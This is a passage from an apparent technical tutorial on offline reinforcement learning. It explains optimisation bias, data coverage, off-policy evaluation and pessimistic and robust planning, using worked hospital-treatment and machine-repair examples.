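Evaluating the policy on separate data, as Mannor and colleagues did, removes the optimisation bias from the forecast, because the errors that made an action look good in the first sample are independent of those in the second. This does not improve the policy itself, and they doubt that any general procedure can, since the loss comes from missing information. Separate evaluation also fails when both samples share an error, for example because the analyst assumed the wrong functional form. For the rare treatment, splitting the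 three records would leave one or two patients in each sample, too few to show much about either the policy or the forecast.

The bias can also accumulate over a sequence of decisions. Suppose a process lasts 100 steps, and each step offers three equally good actions that lead to the same next state. The estimated reward of each action has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. For a policy fixed in advance, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of 10. The planner picks the action with the highest estimate at every step. That estimate is 0.85 too high on average, so the predicted total is about 85 too high.

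### A loss that more data need not remove

No total number of records is guaranteed to remove the problem in the three-record example, even if most of the records show the best action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* using a bandit, which is an MDP with a single state and a single decision.

For a data set of N records, one construction uses a bandit with N³ actions. On average, about 91 percent of the records are of the best action, and the rest are divided equally among the others. With one choice of constants, the best action always gives a reward of 0.8. Every other action gives a reward of 0.84 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 0.42.

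With N = 500, there are 125 million actions. About 455 records show the best action, and the other 45 or so almost certainly each show a different action. About half of these actions gave a reward of 0.84 on their only trial, and the chance that none did is less than one in a billion. Their estimated value is therefore higher than the correct estimate of 0.8 for the best action, so the plug-in policy picks one of them and loses 0.38. Copying the most common action in the records would almost certainly give the optimal policy.

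Increasing N does not reduce the loss, because the proof uses a new bandit with more actions for each N. The best action gets more records, but the remaining records are spread over so many rare actions that each of these still has at most one. Formally, for every N of at least 500 and every ε below 0.3, some bandit with this much data on its best action gives an expected loss of at least ε.

In any fixed bandit with finitely many actions, each recorded with positive probability, the loss goes to zero as records accumulate, but this may take a very long time. In the 500-record bandit, it would take about 14 billion records to give each rare action even ten on average. With exactly ten records each, more than 100,000 of them would still have paid out every time.

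This failure can occur with fewer than N³ actions. It only takes enough rarely tried actions for one of them to look better than the best action by chance. With ten treatments that have three records each, the chance of this is 74 percent. In an MDP with thousands of states, many states may have a few rarely tried actions, and the planner can make this error separately in each.

### Uncertainty along two paths

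With several decisions, a planner can also choose earlier actions in order to reach a badly estimated state. Jamieson, in the lecture *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derives a bound that shows where the resulting loss comes from. The setting is a problem with H steps and known rewards between 0 and 1, in which the records contain n ≥ 1 independent transitions from each state-action pair at each step. Hoeffding's inequality gives each pair an uncertainty

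b(s,a) = H · √( log(8SAH/δ) / (2n(s,a)) ),

with S, A and δ as in the previous section. Only the count n differs between pairs, so a pair with three records has about 18 times the uncertainty of a pair with 1,000.

The proof again bounds separately how much the model undervalues the best policy π⋆ and how much it overvalues the plug-in policy π̂. As in the proof of the simulation lemma, subtracting the two Bellman equations for π̂ splits the overvaluation in a state into two parts. The first is the error from the chosen action's transition row, which is at most b(s,a). The second is the average overvaluation at the next state under P̂, and averaging under the true probabilities P instead changes it by at most another b(s,a). The overvaluation is therefore at most 2b(s,a) plus its true average at the next state. Applying this repeatedly bounds the overvaluation by the sum of 2b along the path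 that π̂ follows in the true environment. The same steps bound the undervaluation of π⋆ by the sum of 2b along the path of π⋆. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the lecture uses separate records for each step, so the values from later steps don't depend on the transitions recorded at the current one.

With high probability, the loss therefore satisfies

loss ≤ 2 · Σ [ w⋆(s,a) + ŵ(s,a) ] · b(s,a),

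where the sum runs over all pairs and steps, and w⋆ and ŵ are the probabilities that π⋆ and π̂ visit the pair at that step.

The term with w⋆ is small if the records cover the best policy well. The term with ŵ depends on which state-action pairs the plug-in policy visits, which is known only after planning. For a single choice between the standard treatment and ten rare ones, a similar argument bounds the loss by the uncertainty of the best treatment plus that of the chosen one. Suppose the standard treatment is best and has 1,000 records, but the policy chooses a rare treatment with three. At δ = 0.05, their uncertainties are 0.055 and 1.007. The bound is therefore 1.062, which is uninformative because two survival rates can't differ by more than 1, and nearly all of it comes from the uncertainty of the chosen treatment.

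Now suppose that the ten rare treatments are available only in a special unit. Doctors transferred 30 patients there, three for each treatment, and every transfer went smoothly. About 15 of the 30 survived. The Bellman equation values the unit by the highest estimated survival rate among its treatments, not by the average across its patients, so with 74 percent probability the model predicts that every transferred patient will survive. The plug-in policy then transfers everyone. An analyst who checked only the transfer decision would see 30 consistent records and miss the error, which is in the next decision, the choice of treatment.

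Jamieson calls this an exploitation trap. The bound alone does not prove that the plug-in policy falls into it, since the loss can be small even when the upper bound is large. The bandit construction shows that the loss can be real even when the best policy has excellent coverage.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives an exact version of the split, with signed errors instead of upper bounds. It calls the part along the best policy's path "intrinsic uncertainty" and shows that no method can eliminate it. It calls the part along the learned policy's path "spurious correlation", because the same data determine both the errors and the policy. A penalty on uncertain pairs can remove the second part from the bound, as a later section explains.

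Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) conclude in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that, without such a penalty, a guarantee for planning may require data that are informative about the value of every policy, because the planner could overvalue and choose any policy that the data describe badly.

The estimate of a policy's value tends to be less precise when the policy often visits state-action pairs that are rare in the data. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a large-sample formula for the variance of the plug-in estimate of a fixed policy's value. At each step, each pair contributes the variance of its outcome multiplied by the square of the policy's probability of visiting it and divided by the pair's share of the data at that step. If the policy visits a pair half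 the time and the pair makes up half the data, its outcome variance is multiplied by 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5. If the pair makes up only 0.1 percent of the data, the multiplier is 250. The formula applies to a policy chosen without looking at the data, so it leaves out the extra error from using the same data to choose the policy.

### Pairs with no observations at all

Jamieson's bound requires at least one record of every state-action pair, and Mannor and colleagues make the same assumption. They expect this assumption to be weak in practice because companies vary their decisions over time. That is plausible for a catalogue problem with 128 pairs and 164 million observations. In other data sets, many pairs have no records, and the analyst has to decide how to model them.

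The worn machine shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the log contains no repairs, but the owner knows the exact rewards and transition probabilities for running the machine. Running a worn machine forever has a value of 5.00 at γ = 0.9. The table compares five conventions for the missing repair row, both when repairs work with probability 0.6 and when they never work.

| Convention | Estimated value of repairing | Plug-in action | Loss if repairs work 60% of the time | Loss if repairs never work |
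|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the action out | none | run | 1.59 | 0 |
| Value of zero | 0 | run | 1.59 | 0 |
| Self-loop: the state stays the same | 4.50 | run | 1.59 | 0 |
| Uniform: all next states equally likely | 6.16 | repair | 0 | 5.00 |
| R-max: best possible outcome | 10 | repair | 0 | 5.00 |

The log is the same in every row, so the convention alone decides the action. None of the five is best in both cases.

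Giving actions with no records a value of zero is cautious only under some reward scales. Rashidinejad and colleagues do this with rewards between 0 and 1, so zero is the worst possible value. If rewards are costs between −1 and 0, zero is the best possible value, and unrecorded actions look at least as good as any recorded one. Suppose a hospital model scores survival as +1 and death as −1, so that zero corresponds to a survival rate of 50 percent. For patients whose best recorded treatment saves 40 percent, the plug-in policy would choose a treatment with no records. A programmer who fills a table with zeros before entering the data may adopt this convention without noticing.

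A self-loop assumes that the action leaves the state unchanged. In the earlier plant example, skipping maintenance earned a reward of 1 per step and the safe action earned 0.9, but skipping could break the plant permanently. If the log contained no skipped maintenance and the owner knew the immediate rewards, a model with a self-loop would predict a reward of 1 per step forever for skipping, so the plug-in policy would skip maintenance at every discount factor.

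Leaving out the unrecorded actions avoids these problems. *BATS* (2022) describes building a finite MDP from only the states and actions in the data. It assumes a deterministic environment, where one observation reveals the transition exactly. In a random environment, the same rule excludes a treatment with no records but includes one whose only recorded patient survived. That treatment's estimated survival rate is 100 percent, so it appears to be the best.

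The R-max convention comes from *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) and is meant for exploration. Until a state-action pair has a set number of observations, the model gives it the maximum reward and a transition to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the optimal policy of this model either performs nearly optimally in the true environment or has a good chance of visiting a pair that still has too few observations. If repairs never work, the owner learns this after enough failures, updates the model and goes back to running the machine.

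With fixed records the model is never updated, so the policy keeps repairing a machine that can't be repaired, and the loss is the full 5.00. Used on hospital records, R-max would choose the treatments that doctors had never or hardly ever given, without the further observations that justify choosing them.

Smoothing treats unseen and rarely seen pairs in the same way by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, derive the rule from a Dirichlet prior, a standard probability distribution over transition rows:

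P̂(s′ | s,a) = (imaginary count of s′ + real count of s′) ÷ (total imaginary count + total real count).

If every possible next state gets the same imaginary count, a pair with no data gets uniform transitions, and the estimate moves towards the observed frequencies as data arrive. This resembles Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, which is a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Such an analysis pulls noisy estimates towards a common value more strongly than precise ones.

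How well this works depends on the number of imaginary observations. If the hospital adds one imaginary survivor and one imaginary death to each treatment, the rare treatment with three survivors gets an estimate of 4/5, or 80.0 percent. The standard treatment gets 801/1,002, or 79.9 percent, so the rare treatment still ranks higher. With two of each, the estimates are 71.4 and 79.9 percent, and the standard treatment ranks higher. In a model with 10,000 states, even one imaginary transition to each state can be far too many. A pair with 1,000 real observations would then have 10,000 imaginary ones, which would make up 91 percent of the data behind its estimated transition probabilities.

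## What a fixed set of records cannot show

In the earlier example of a log without repairs, none of the five conventions for the missing estimate was best both when repairs work with probability 0.6 and when they never work. No other method that uses only the log can be best in both cases either. When nobody repairs the machine, the two environments produce the same logs with the same probabilities, so the method cannot distinguish them. A policy that repairs a worn machine with probability 0.19 at each step is not optimal in either environment, but it limits the loss to about 0.94 in both.

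Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the probability distribution of the data determines it. The success rate of repairs is not identifiable from this log, so a million more records from an owner who never repairs would not help. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a paper on multi-step reasoning, proves more generally that if a policy never takes an action in some situations, its data do not identify what the action does there. Learning this requires either new data from taking the action in those situations or an assumption that links the unobserved effects to observed ones.

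*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes the assumption that rewards change smoothly. Suppose 70 percent of patients survive at a dose of 20 mg, nobody has received more, and the analyst assumes that survival changes by at most one percentage point per milligram. The survival rate at 30 mg then lies between 60 and 80 percent, and at 60 mg between 30 and 100 percent. The analyst can't use the records to test the assumption at doses that nobody received.

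Another common response is to drop the situations with no data. A hospital could exclude every type of patient that never received a new drug and estimate the drug's effect in the others. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this changes the population under study, so the estimate doesn't help if the excluded patients are the ones the hospital wants to treat.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

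Most records fall between full coverage and none. The usual measure of coverage compares how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the single-policy concentrability coefficient as

C⋆ = max over (s,a) of d⋆(s,a) / d_b(s,a),

where d⋆(s,a) is the pair's share of the optimal policy's discounted visits and d_b(s,a) is its share of the records. The coefficient is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the records match the optimal policy's visits exactly.

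If the machine starts in good condition and γ = 0.9, running a good machine accounts for 78 percent of the optimal policy's discounted visits, and repairing a worn one accounts for 22 percent. Suppose these pairs make up 60 and 2 percent of the log, and the other 38 percent shows worn machines being run. Dividing each pair's share of visits by its share of the log gives 1.3 and 11, so C⋆ is 11. The many records of running a worn machine do not reduce C⋆, because the optimal policy never does this. If the log contained no repairs, C⋆ would be infinite.

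All-policy coverage is a much stronger requirement because it limits this ratio for every policy. In the earlier hospital example, the standard treatment has 1,000 records and ten rare treatments have three each. If the standard treatment is best, C⋆ is 1,030/1,000, or 1.03. But a policy that chooses a rare treatment has a ratio of 1,030/3, so the all-policy coefficient is about 343, even though the records cover the best policy almost perfectly.

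Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that guarantees for planning with unadjusted estimates depend on the all-policy coefficient, while methods that penalise uncertainty (described in the next section) need only single-policy coverage.

For one such method, Li and colleagues prove that on the order of SC⋆/((1−γ)³ε²) records are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example with 10,000 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 10⁷ times C⋆. With C⋆ = 1, it is a fifth of the 5×10⁷ samples that equal sampling needs, because the records don't have to cover the other four actions in each state. With C⋆ = 11, it is about twice as many as equal sampling needs. These figures omit constant factors, and the one in Li and colleagues' proof is about three million.

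Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of records any method needs, using a refined coefficient that caps d⋆(s,a) at 1/S. The cap matters when the optimal policy visits a few pairs very often. If a pair accounts for half of the optimal policy's visits and 1 percent of the records, its uncapped ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50. With 10,000 states, its capped ratio is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. One percent of the records is a hundred times the average share per state, so this pair doesn't limit learning. The upper bound also holds with the refined coefficient, so no method can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

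When C⋆ is infinite, the records cannot identify the optimal policy without further assumptions, but they may still support an improvement on current practice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* is therefore too broad in concluding that consistent policy improvement is impossible in this case. Suppose doctors divide patients equally between two treatments that save 70 and 80 percent, and a third, untried treatment would save 90 percent. C⋆ is infinite, but with enough records the hospital can learn to give everyone the treatment that saves 80 percent. Jiang and Xie make the general point that a learner can compete with any policy that the data cover.

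An analyst can't calculate C⋆ from the records because it depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown. The counts show which state-action pairs are missing, but not whether the optimal policy would visit them.

### The cost of choosing the logging policy in advance

Suppose an organisation can choose how to collect its records, but must fix the rule, called the logging policy, before it sees any data. Choosing every action at random gives good coverage for a single decision, but it can fail badly over many steps, because some states can be reached only by a particular sequence of actions that random choices are unlikely to produce.

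Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case any method needs at least order

A^min(S−1,H) / ε²

episodes of length H to find a policy within ε of the best, however the organisation chooses its logging policy. The bound applies to the plug-in policy and to methods that penalise uncertainty, since it comes from information that is missing from the data.

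The proof uses a chain of H states, like a combination lock. In each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. The correct action is the one the logging policy takes least often, so the policy takes it with probability at most 1/A. Only the correct action in the last state gives a reward, which is random with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2ε in one version of the MDP and −2ε in the other. The best policy completes the sequence in the first version and avoids completing it in the second.

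Only episodes that complete the sequence help distinguish the two versions. With four actions and ten steps, uniform random choice completes it about once in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. Each completion gives one noisy observation of the reward, and determining the sign of the mean reward takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. For ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 percent, the explicit bound in the proof is about 21 million episodes.

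An adaptive learner needs only about 100 episodes. Each failure rules out one action in one state, so after at most 27 failures the learner knows how to reach the last state. It then needs up to three more episodes to find the action with the random reward, and must repeat that action about 70 times to determine the sign of its mean reward with 95 percent confidence. Under generative sampling, the learner can skip the chain and sample the last state directly.

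The exponent contains S − 1 because each step of the chain needs its own state and one of the S states is the dead end. If the logging policy isn't uniform, the worst case is even harder, because the sequence can require the rarest action in every state. If the policy gives each of those actions a probability of 0.05, it completes the sequence about once in 10 trillion (20¹⁰) episodes.

Collecting the records with a good policy does not help either. In the example, a logging policy that almost always reaches the dead end is within 0.2 of the optimum, but finding a policy within 0.1 still takes the same exponential number of episodes. For long-run average reward, Xiao and colleagues show that no finite number of episodes is enough, because the transition to the informative state can be arbitrarily rare.

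### Why real problems can be easier

Real problems rarely resemble a combination lock, which is hard because a single mistake makes all later states unreachable. If a patient can recover from a poor treatment decision, many different sequences of decisions lead to the same states, so the records can cover those states without containing any particular sequence. Jiang and Xie give the extreme case of one state and two actions. If actions are chosen uniformly at random, a given ten-step sequence appears on average once in 1,024 episodes, but each action makes up about half of the data, so a moderate number of episodes is enough to evaluate every policy.

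Short episodes also help. Four actions over three steps give only 64 sequences, so random choice completes any one of them fairly often.

In other problems, many states share the same underlying structure. In a low-rank MDP, each transition probability is a sum of d products, with one factor depending on the current state-action pair and the other on the next state. Jiang and Xie report that for any such MDP, some data distribution has an all-policy coefficient of at most d times the number of actions, however many states there are. With five actions and d = 10, the bound is 50. The result shows only that such a distribution exists, so the coefficient for an existing set of records may be much larger.

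Records can also come from someone who already acts well. Xiao and colleagues observe that promising benchmark results almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They call this unrealistic and argue that it favours methods that stay close to the data. Records from competent doctors may be closer to such data than records of random choices are, but they contain no examples of treatments that all the doctors avoid.

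### Harms too rare to appear

A state-action pair can have hundreds of records and still be missing its most important outcome. If each use of a treatment causes death with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no deaths in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none occur, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives roughly p = 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

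| Uses without a death | Death rate in the empirical MDP | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Suppose a standard treatment has a well-established death rate of 0.5 percent, and a new treatment that is otherwise equally good has been used 300 times without a death. The plug-in policy switches to the new treatment, although it could be twice as deadly as the standard one. If its true death rate were 1 percent, 300 uses would still pass without a death about 4.9 percent of the time. Showing with about 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below 0.5 percent would take about 600 uses without a death.

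The bound is weaker when an analyst examines many pairs. If 1,000 pairs have each been used 300 times with no deaths, a bound that holds for all of them at once with 95 percent confidence is about 3.2 percent. The risk also accumulates over repeated steps. A patient who faces a 1 percent risk of death at each of 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of dying, while the empirical MDP predicts no deaths.

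The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble past ones. If doctors gave the treatment only to patients who looked strong enough for it, confounding can hide the risk to weaker patients, even after 3,000 uses without a death.

### Testing a new policy on old records

A hospital would like to test a new policy before using it. Off-policy evaluation estimates the policy's value from data that another policy produced, but the same gaps in coverage that made the policy hard to learn also make its value hard to estimate.

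The simplest way to evaluate a new policy from a fixed set of records is to compute its value in the estimated model, but this repeats the model's errors. Holding out separate records for evaluation removes the bias from selecting actions whose estimated values are too high by chance. However, if a state-action pair never appears in the full set of records, the held-out records provide no information about it either.

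Held-out records don't even provide a simple way to choose between two estimated value functions. The obvious score is the average squared difference between a state's estimated value and the recorded reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains that this score fails because it includes the variance of the next state's estimated value, so it favours estimates that make the possible next states look too similar.

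For example, suppose a treatment leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the process then ends with a reward of 10 from X or 0 from Y. Without discounting, the true values are 5 for the treatment, 10 for X and 0 for Y. Suppose also that the analyst chooses the values that minimize the average squared difference between the value at each step and the reward plus the value of the next state. If half of the records are of the treatment and a quarter each are of X and Y, this average is 12.5 for the true values but 6.25 for the wrong values 5, 7.5 and 2.5. The analyst would therefore choose the wrong values even with unlimited data.

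van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each candidate's one-step errors by the difference between that candidate and another one, then average the products. For the true values, the errors average zero at every pair, so their score is zero in the example. The wrong values score 3.125. The full method subtracts a penalty and picks the candidate with the smallest worst-case score over all comparisons. In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the basic version often chose more accurately than an earlier tournament method. The theory assumes that the new policy visits only pairs that the data cover, so the method can't detect errors in the value of an untried treatment.

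### Importance weighting and effective sample size

Importance weighting avoids a model of the environment. It gives each recorded episode the weight

w = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s),

where π and π_b are the probabilities that the new policy and the behaviour policy choose the recorded action. The estimate is the average of each episode's weight times its total reward. It is unbiased if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take, and the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities.

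The difficulty is that a few episodes may carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is n when all n episodes have equal weights, and k when k of them have equal weights and the rest have zero. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which uses this measure in training language models, credits it to work by Kong from the 1990s.

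Suppose the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, and each episode has ten decisions. An episode has a positive weight only if the doctors chose the policy's action all ten times. The table shows the case where they match the policy with the same probability at every step.

| Chance of the same choice at one step | Chance of ten matches | Expected effective sample size from 10,000 episodes |
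|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 5,987 |
| 80% | 11% | 1,074 |
| 50% | 0.098% | 9.8 |
| 25% | 0.000095% | 0.0095 |

A policy that sometimes randomises reduces the problem but does not solve it. If doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability and the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.8, each step multiplies an episode's weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 per step, or 21.6 over ten steps, so 10,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 10,000/21.6, or 460. About ten of those episodes carry 11 percent of the total weight.

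The observed weights can also understate the problem. In a simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the true variance of the weights rises from 2.8 with four steps to 5.8 billion with 64. Yet an estimate from 100,000 episodes gave a lower variance for 64 steps than for 32, because the episodes with the largest weights were too rare to appear. In another long-horizon analysis, *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the calculations often produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

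Even a large medical registry may not be enough to evaluate a policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment in a registry of 129,000 patients, found an effective sample size of only 0.21 percent and ruled out importance weighting. The learning algorithm's own estimates of the policy's value were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation.

### Using the Markov property

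Weighting whole episodes ignores that different histories can lead to the same state. In a true MDP, the analyst can weight each recorded decision by how often the new policy visits that state-action pair, relative to how often the pair appears in the records. In Jiang and Xie's one-state example, 10,000 ten-step episodes contain 100,000 decisions, about half of them with the first action. To evaluate always taking that action, the analyst gives each decision that took it a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of zero. The effective sample size is about 50,000 decisions, compared with about ten episodes when whole episodes are weighted.

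In larger problems the analyst must estimate these ratios, which again requires coverage. The method also assumes that the recorded states capture everything that links past actions to future outcomes. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that efficient methods exist when this condition holds, but that when it doesn't, the variance of general methods usually grows exponentially with the horizon. If the records omit part of the patient's condition, the analyst therefore has to choose between a method that may be biased and one that may be too noisy to use.

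Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights to correct some of the model's errors. They still need coverage, because sparse data make the weights more variable and force the model to extrapolate further, as *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) points out. Agreement between methods gives only limited reassurance. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating it as a diagnostic, since the methods may share a false assumption. For example, if the records omit disease severity, a model and a weighted estimate can give the same wrong answer.

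Evaluation is much more reliable for policies close to current practice. If the new policy is never more than 1.1 times as likely as the doctors to choose an action, no ten-step episode has an importance weight above 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The effective sample size from 10,000 episodes is then at least about 3,900. A hospital could test a series of small changes this way, collecting new records after each one.

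An organisation that is still collecting data can also plan for later evaluation. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to set the probability of each action during data collection so that later estimates have low bias and variance. If an unusual action is taken 1 percent of the time, 10,000 single-decision cases give about 100 observations of it. At the same rate, only about one episode in 10²⁰ would match a policy that takes the action ten times in a row.

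## Planning methods that allow for estimation error

An analyst who can't collect more records can still change how the planner uses the existing ones. Plug-in planning gives a survival rate estimated from three patients as much weight as one estimated from 1,000. Under pessimism, the planner lowers the estimated value of each state-action pair in proportion to the uncertainty in that estimate, and plans with the lowered values.

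For a single decision among A actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract the penalty

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2n(a)) )

from the average recorded reward of action a, where n(a) is its number of records. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ every action's true average reward is within b(a) of its estimate. The lowered value is then a lower bound on the true one, and the rule picks the action with the highest lower bound.

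In the earlier hospital example, the standard treatment saved 80 percent of 1,000 patients, and ten rare treatments had three records each. At δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.055 for the standard treatment and 1.007 for each rare one. The standard treatment's lower bound is therefore 0.745, while a rare treatment that saved all three of its patients has a lower bound of about zero, so the hospital keeps the standard treatment. If the true survival rate for each rare treatment is 50 percent, this policy saves 80 percent of patients, compared with an average of 58 percent for the plug-in policy.

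The same penalty delays adopting treatments that really are better. The table shows how many records a rare treatment needs before its lower bound exceeds 0.745.

| Observed survival | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47 |
| 95% | 73 |
| 90% | 127 |
| 85% | 276 |
| 81% | 717 |

If a treatment with three records in fact saves 95 percent of patients, 15 more of every 100 patients die under the pessimistic policy than would with that treatment. This loss continues because the hospital never uses the treatment and so never collects more records of it.

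Part of this delay arises because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that survival rates near 100 percent vary less from sample to sample. With exact binomial bounds that hold for all 11 treatments at once at the same overall confidence, the lower bound on the survival rate for the treatment with three survivors is 17 percent instead of zero. Under these bounds, 38 survivors out of 40 would be enough to replace the standard treatment.

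### Pessimistic value iteration

With several decisions, the planner applies a penalty at every step. Jamieson gives the algorithm, called pessimistic value iteration, for a problem with H steps and known rewards between 0 and 1. The penalty b(s,a) is the uncertainty from the earlier two-path bound, which is proportional to H/√n(s,a). The planner starts at the last step, where only the known reward remains, and works backwards:

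1. For each state-action pair, add the reward to the average lower value of the next state under the estimated probabilities.
2. Subtract b(s,a).
3. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
4. Give each state the highest result among its actions, and record that action as the policy's choice.

Li and colleagues include the replacement by zero in their version. This replacement is harmless because no policy can have a value below zero, and it keeps the values within the range assumed in Hoeffding's inequality.

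Working backwards also protects earlier decisions. Suppose again that the ten rare treatments are available only in a special unit, and that all 30 recorded transfers went smoothly. Each treatment in the unit has a lower bound of about zero, so the planner assigns the unit a value of about zero and keeps patients on the standard treatment.

### Why the value is a lower bound

Let L(s) be the lower value of state s, and let π̃ be the resulting policy. The proof shows that, with high probability, Hoeffding's inequality holds for all pairs at once, and that L(s) then never exceeds V(s), the true value of π̃.

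At the last step the two are equal. Suppose the claim holds at the next step, and let a be the action that π̃ takes in s. If L(s) is zero, the claim is immediate. Otherwise

L(s) = r(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s,a) · L(s′) − b(s,a).

The estimated average of L exceeds its true average by at most b(s,a), so subtracting b(s,a) gives

L(s) ≤ r(s,a) + Σ P(s′ | s,a) · L(s′) ≤ r(s,a) + Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V(s′) = V(s).

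The second inequality uses the claim at the next step. The argument then repeats back to the first step.

The policy loss is therefore at most V⋆(s) − L(s). To bound this difference, consider the optimal action a⋆. The planner chose the action with the highest lowered value, so L(s) is at least the lowered value of a⋆. Subtracting that value from V⋆(s) gives

V⋆(s) − L(s) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s,a⋆) · [V⋆(s′) − L(s′)] + Σ [P(s′ | s,a⋆) − P̂(s′ | s,a⋆)] · L(s′) + b(s,a⋆).

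The middle term is at most b(s,a⋆), so each step adds at most 2b(s,a⋆) to the difference. Following the optimal policy from the first step gives

loss ≤ 2 · Σ w⋆(s,a) · b(s,a),

where w⋆(s,a) is the probability that the optimal policy visits the pair at a given step. The bound for the plug-in policy had a second sum, over the path of the learned policy. That sum disappears because pessimism does not overvalue its own policy.

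If the standard treatment is best, the corresponding bound for the single hospital decision falls from 1.062 for the plug-in policy to 0.110 for the pessimistic policy. If a rare treatment with three records is best, the bound is 2.01, which guarantees nothing. Pessimism removes the loss from overestimating poorly recorded actions, but it doesn't help identify when one of them is the best.

A plug-in forecast tends to be too high, whereas the pessimistic value is a lower bound that the policy will probably exceed. In the example, the hospital keeps a treatment that saves 80 percent of patients, but the pessimistic estimate is 74.5 percent. A manager who compared that estimate with the current survival rate might wrongly conclude that the policy would make things worse.

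### The number of records that pessimism needs

Li and colleagues proved their rate of SC⋆/((1−γ)³ε²) records, which is optimal up to logarithms, for a version of pessimistic value iteration.

The earlier analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues required SC⋆/((1−γ)⁵ε²) records, which is 100 times as many as in Li and colleagues' analysis at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times as many at γ = 0.99. The earlier algorithm used a fresh part of the data in every sweep of value iteration, so that the values from one sweep did not depend on the data in the next. Li and colleagues reuse all the data in every sweep.

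They also replace the Hoeffding penalty with one based on Bernstein's inequality. Its main term is

√( c · log(N/((1−γ)δ)) · Var(V) / n(s,a) ),

where N is the total number of records, c is a constant, and Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under the estimated probabilities. A state-action pair whose possible next states have similar values then gets a small penalty even with a moderate count. For example, if next-state values can range over 10 units but have a standard deviation of 1, the main term of a standard Bernstein bound is about a fifth of the Hoeffding bound.

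Some methods estimate values without building a model. According to Li and colleagues, the best such method had the optimal rate only for losses up to 1−γ. In the running example with 10,000 states and γ = 0.9, reaching a loss of 1−γ = 0.1 takes about 10⁹ · C⋆ records, while the pessimistic planner has a guarantee for a loss of 1 with about 10⁷ · C⋆ records. These figures ignore constants and logarithms.

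The constants matter in practice. The proof allows c = 144. The penalty also has a second term, proportional to 1/n(s,a), and is capped at the maximum value. With ten million records, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, every pair with fewer than about 6,200 records gets the maximum penalty, so the planner would treat a pair with 6,000 records as if it had none. An analyst will usually want a smaller constant, but then the proof no longer guarantees that the values are lower bounds.

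### Planning for the worst plausible model

A robust MDP represents uncertainty as a set of possible models, called the uncertainty set, and the planner looks for the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published the theory in 2005. A common uncertainty set contains every model whose transition row for each state-action pair is within an L1 distance e(s,a) of the estimated row. This distance is larger for pairs with fewer records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) also uses this set.

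Analysts usually define such sets row by row, so that the true row for one pair can be anywhere in its own set, whatever the other rows are. The planner can then find the worst row for each pair separately, and the Bellman equation keeps its form:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over P in U(s,a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) ],

where U(s,a) is the set of possible rows for the pair. With an L1 limit of e, the minimum moves a probability of e/2 from the best next states to the worst one. If one unknown quantity affected several rows at once, such as the quality of a batch of spare parts, the planner couldn't choose the worst rows independently, and the problem can become computationally intractable.

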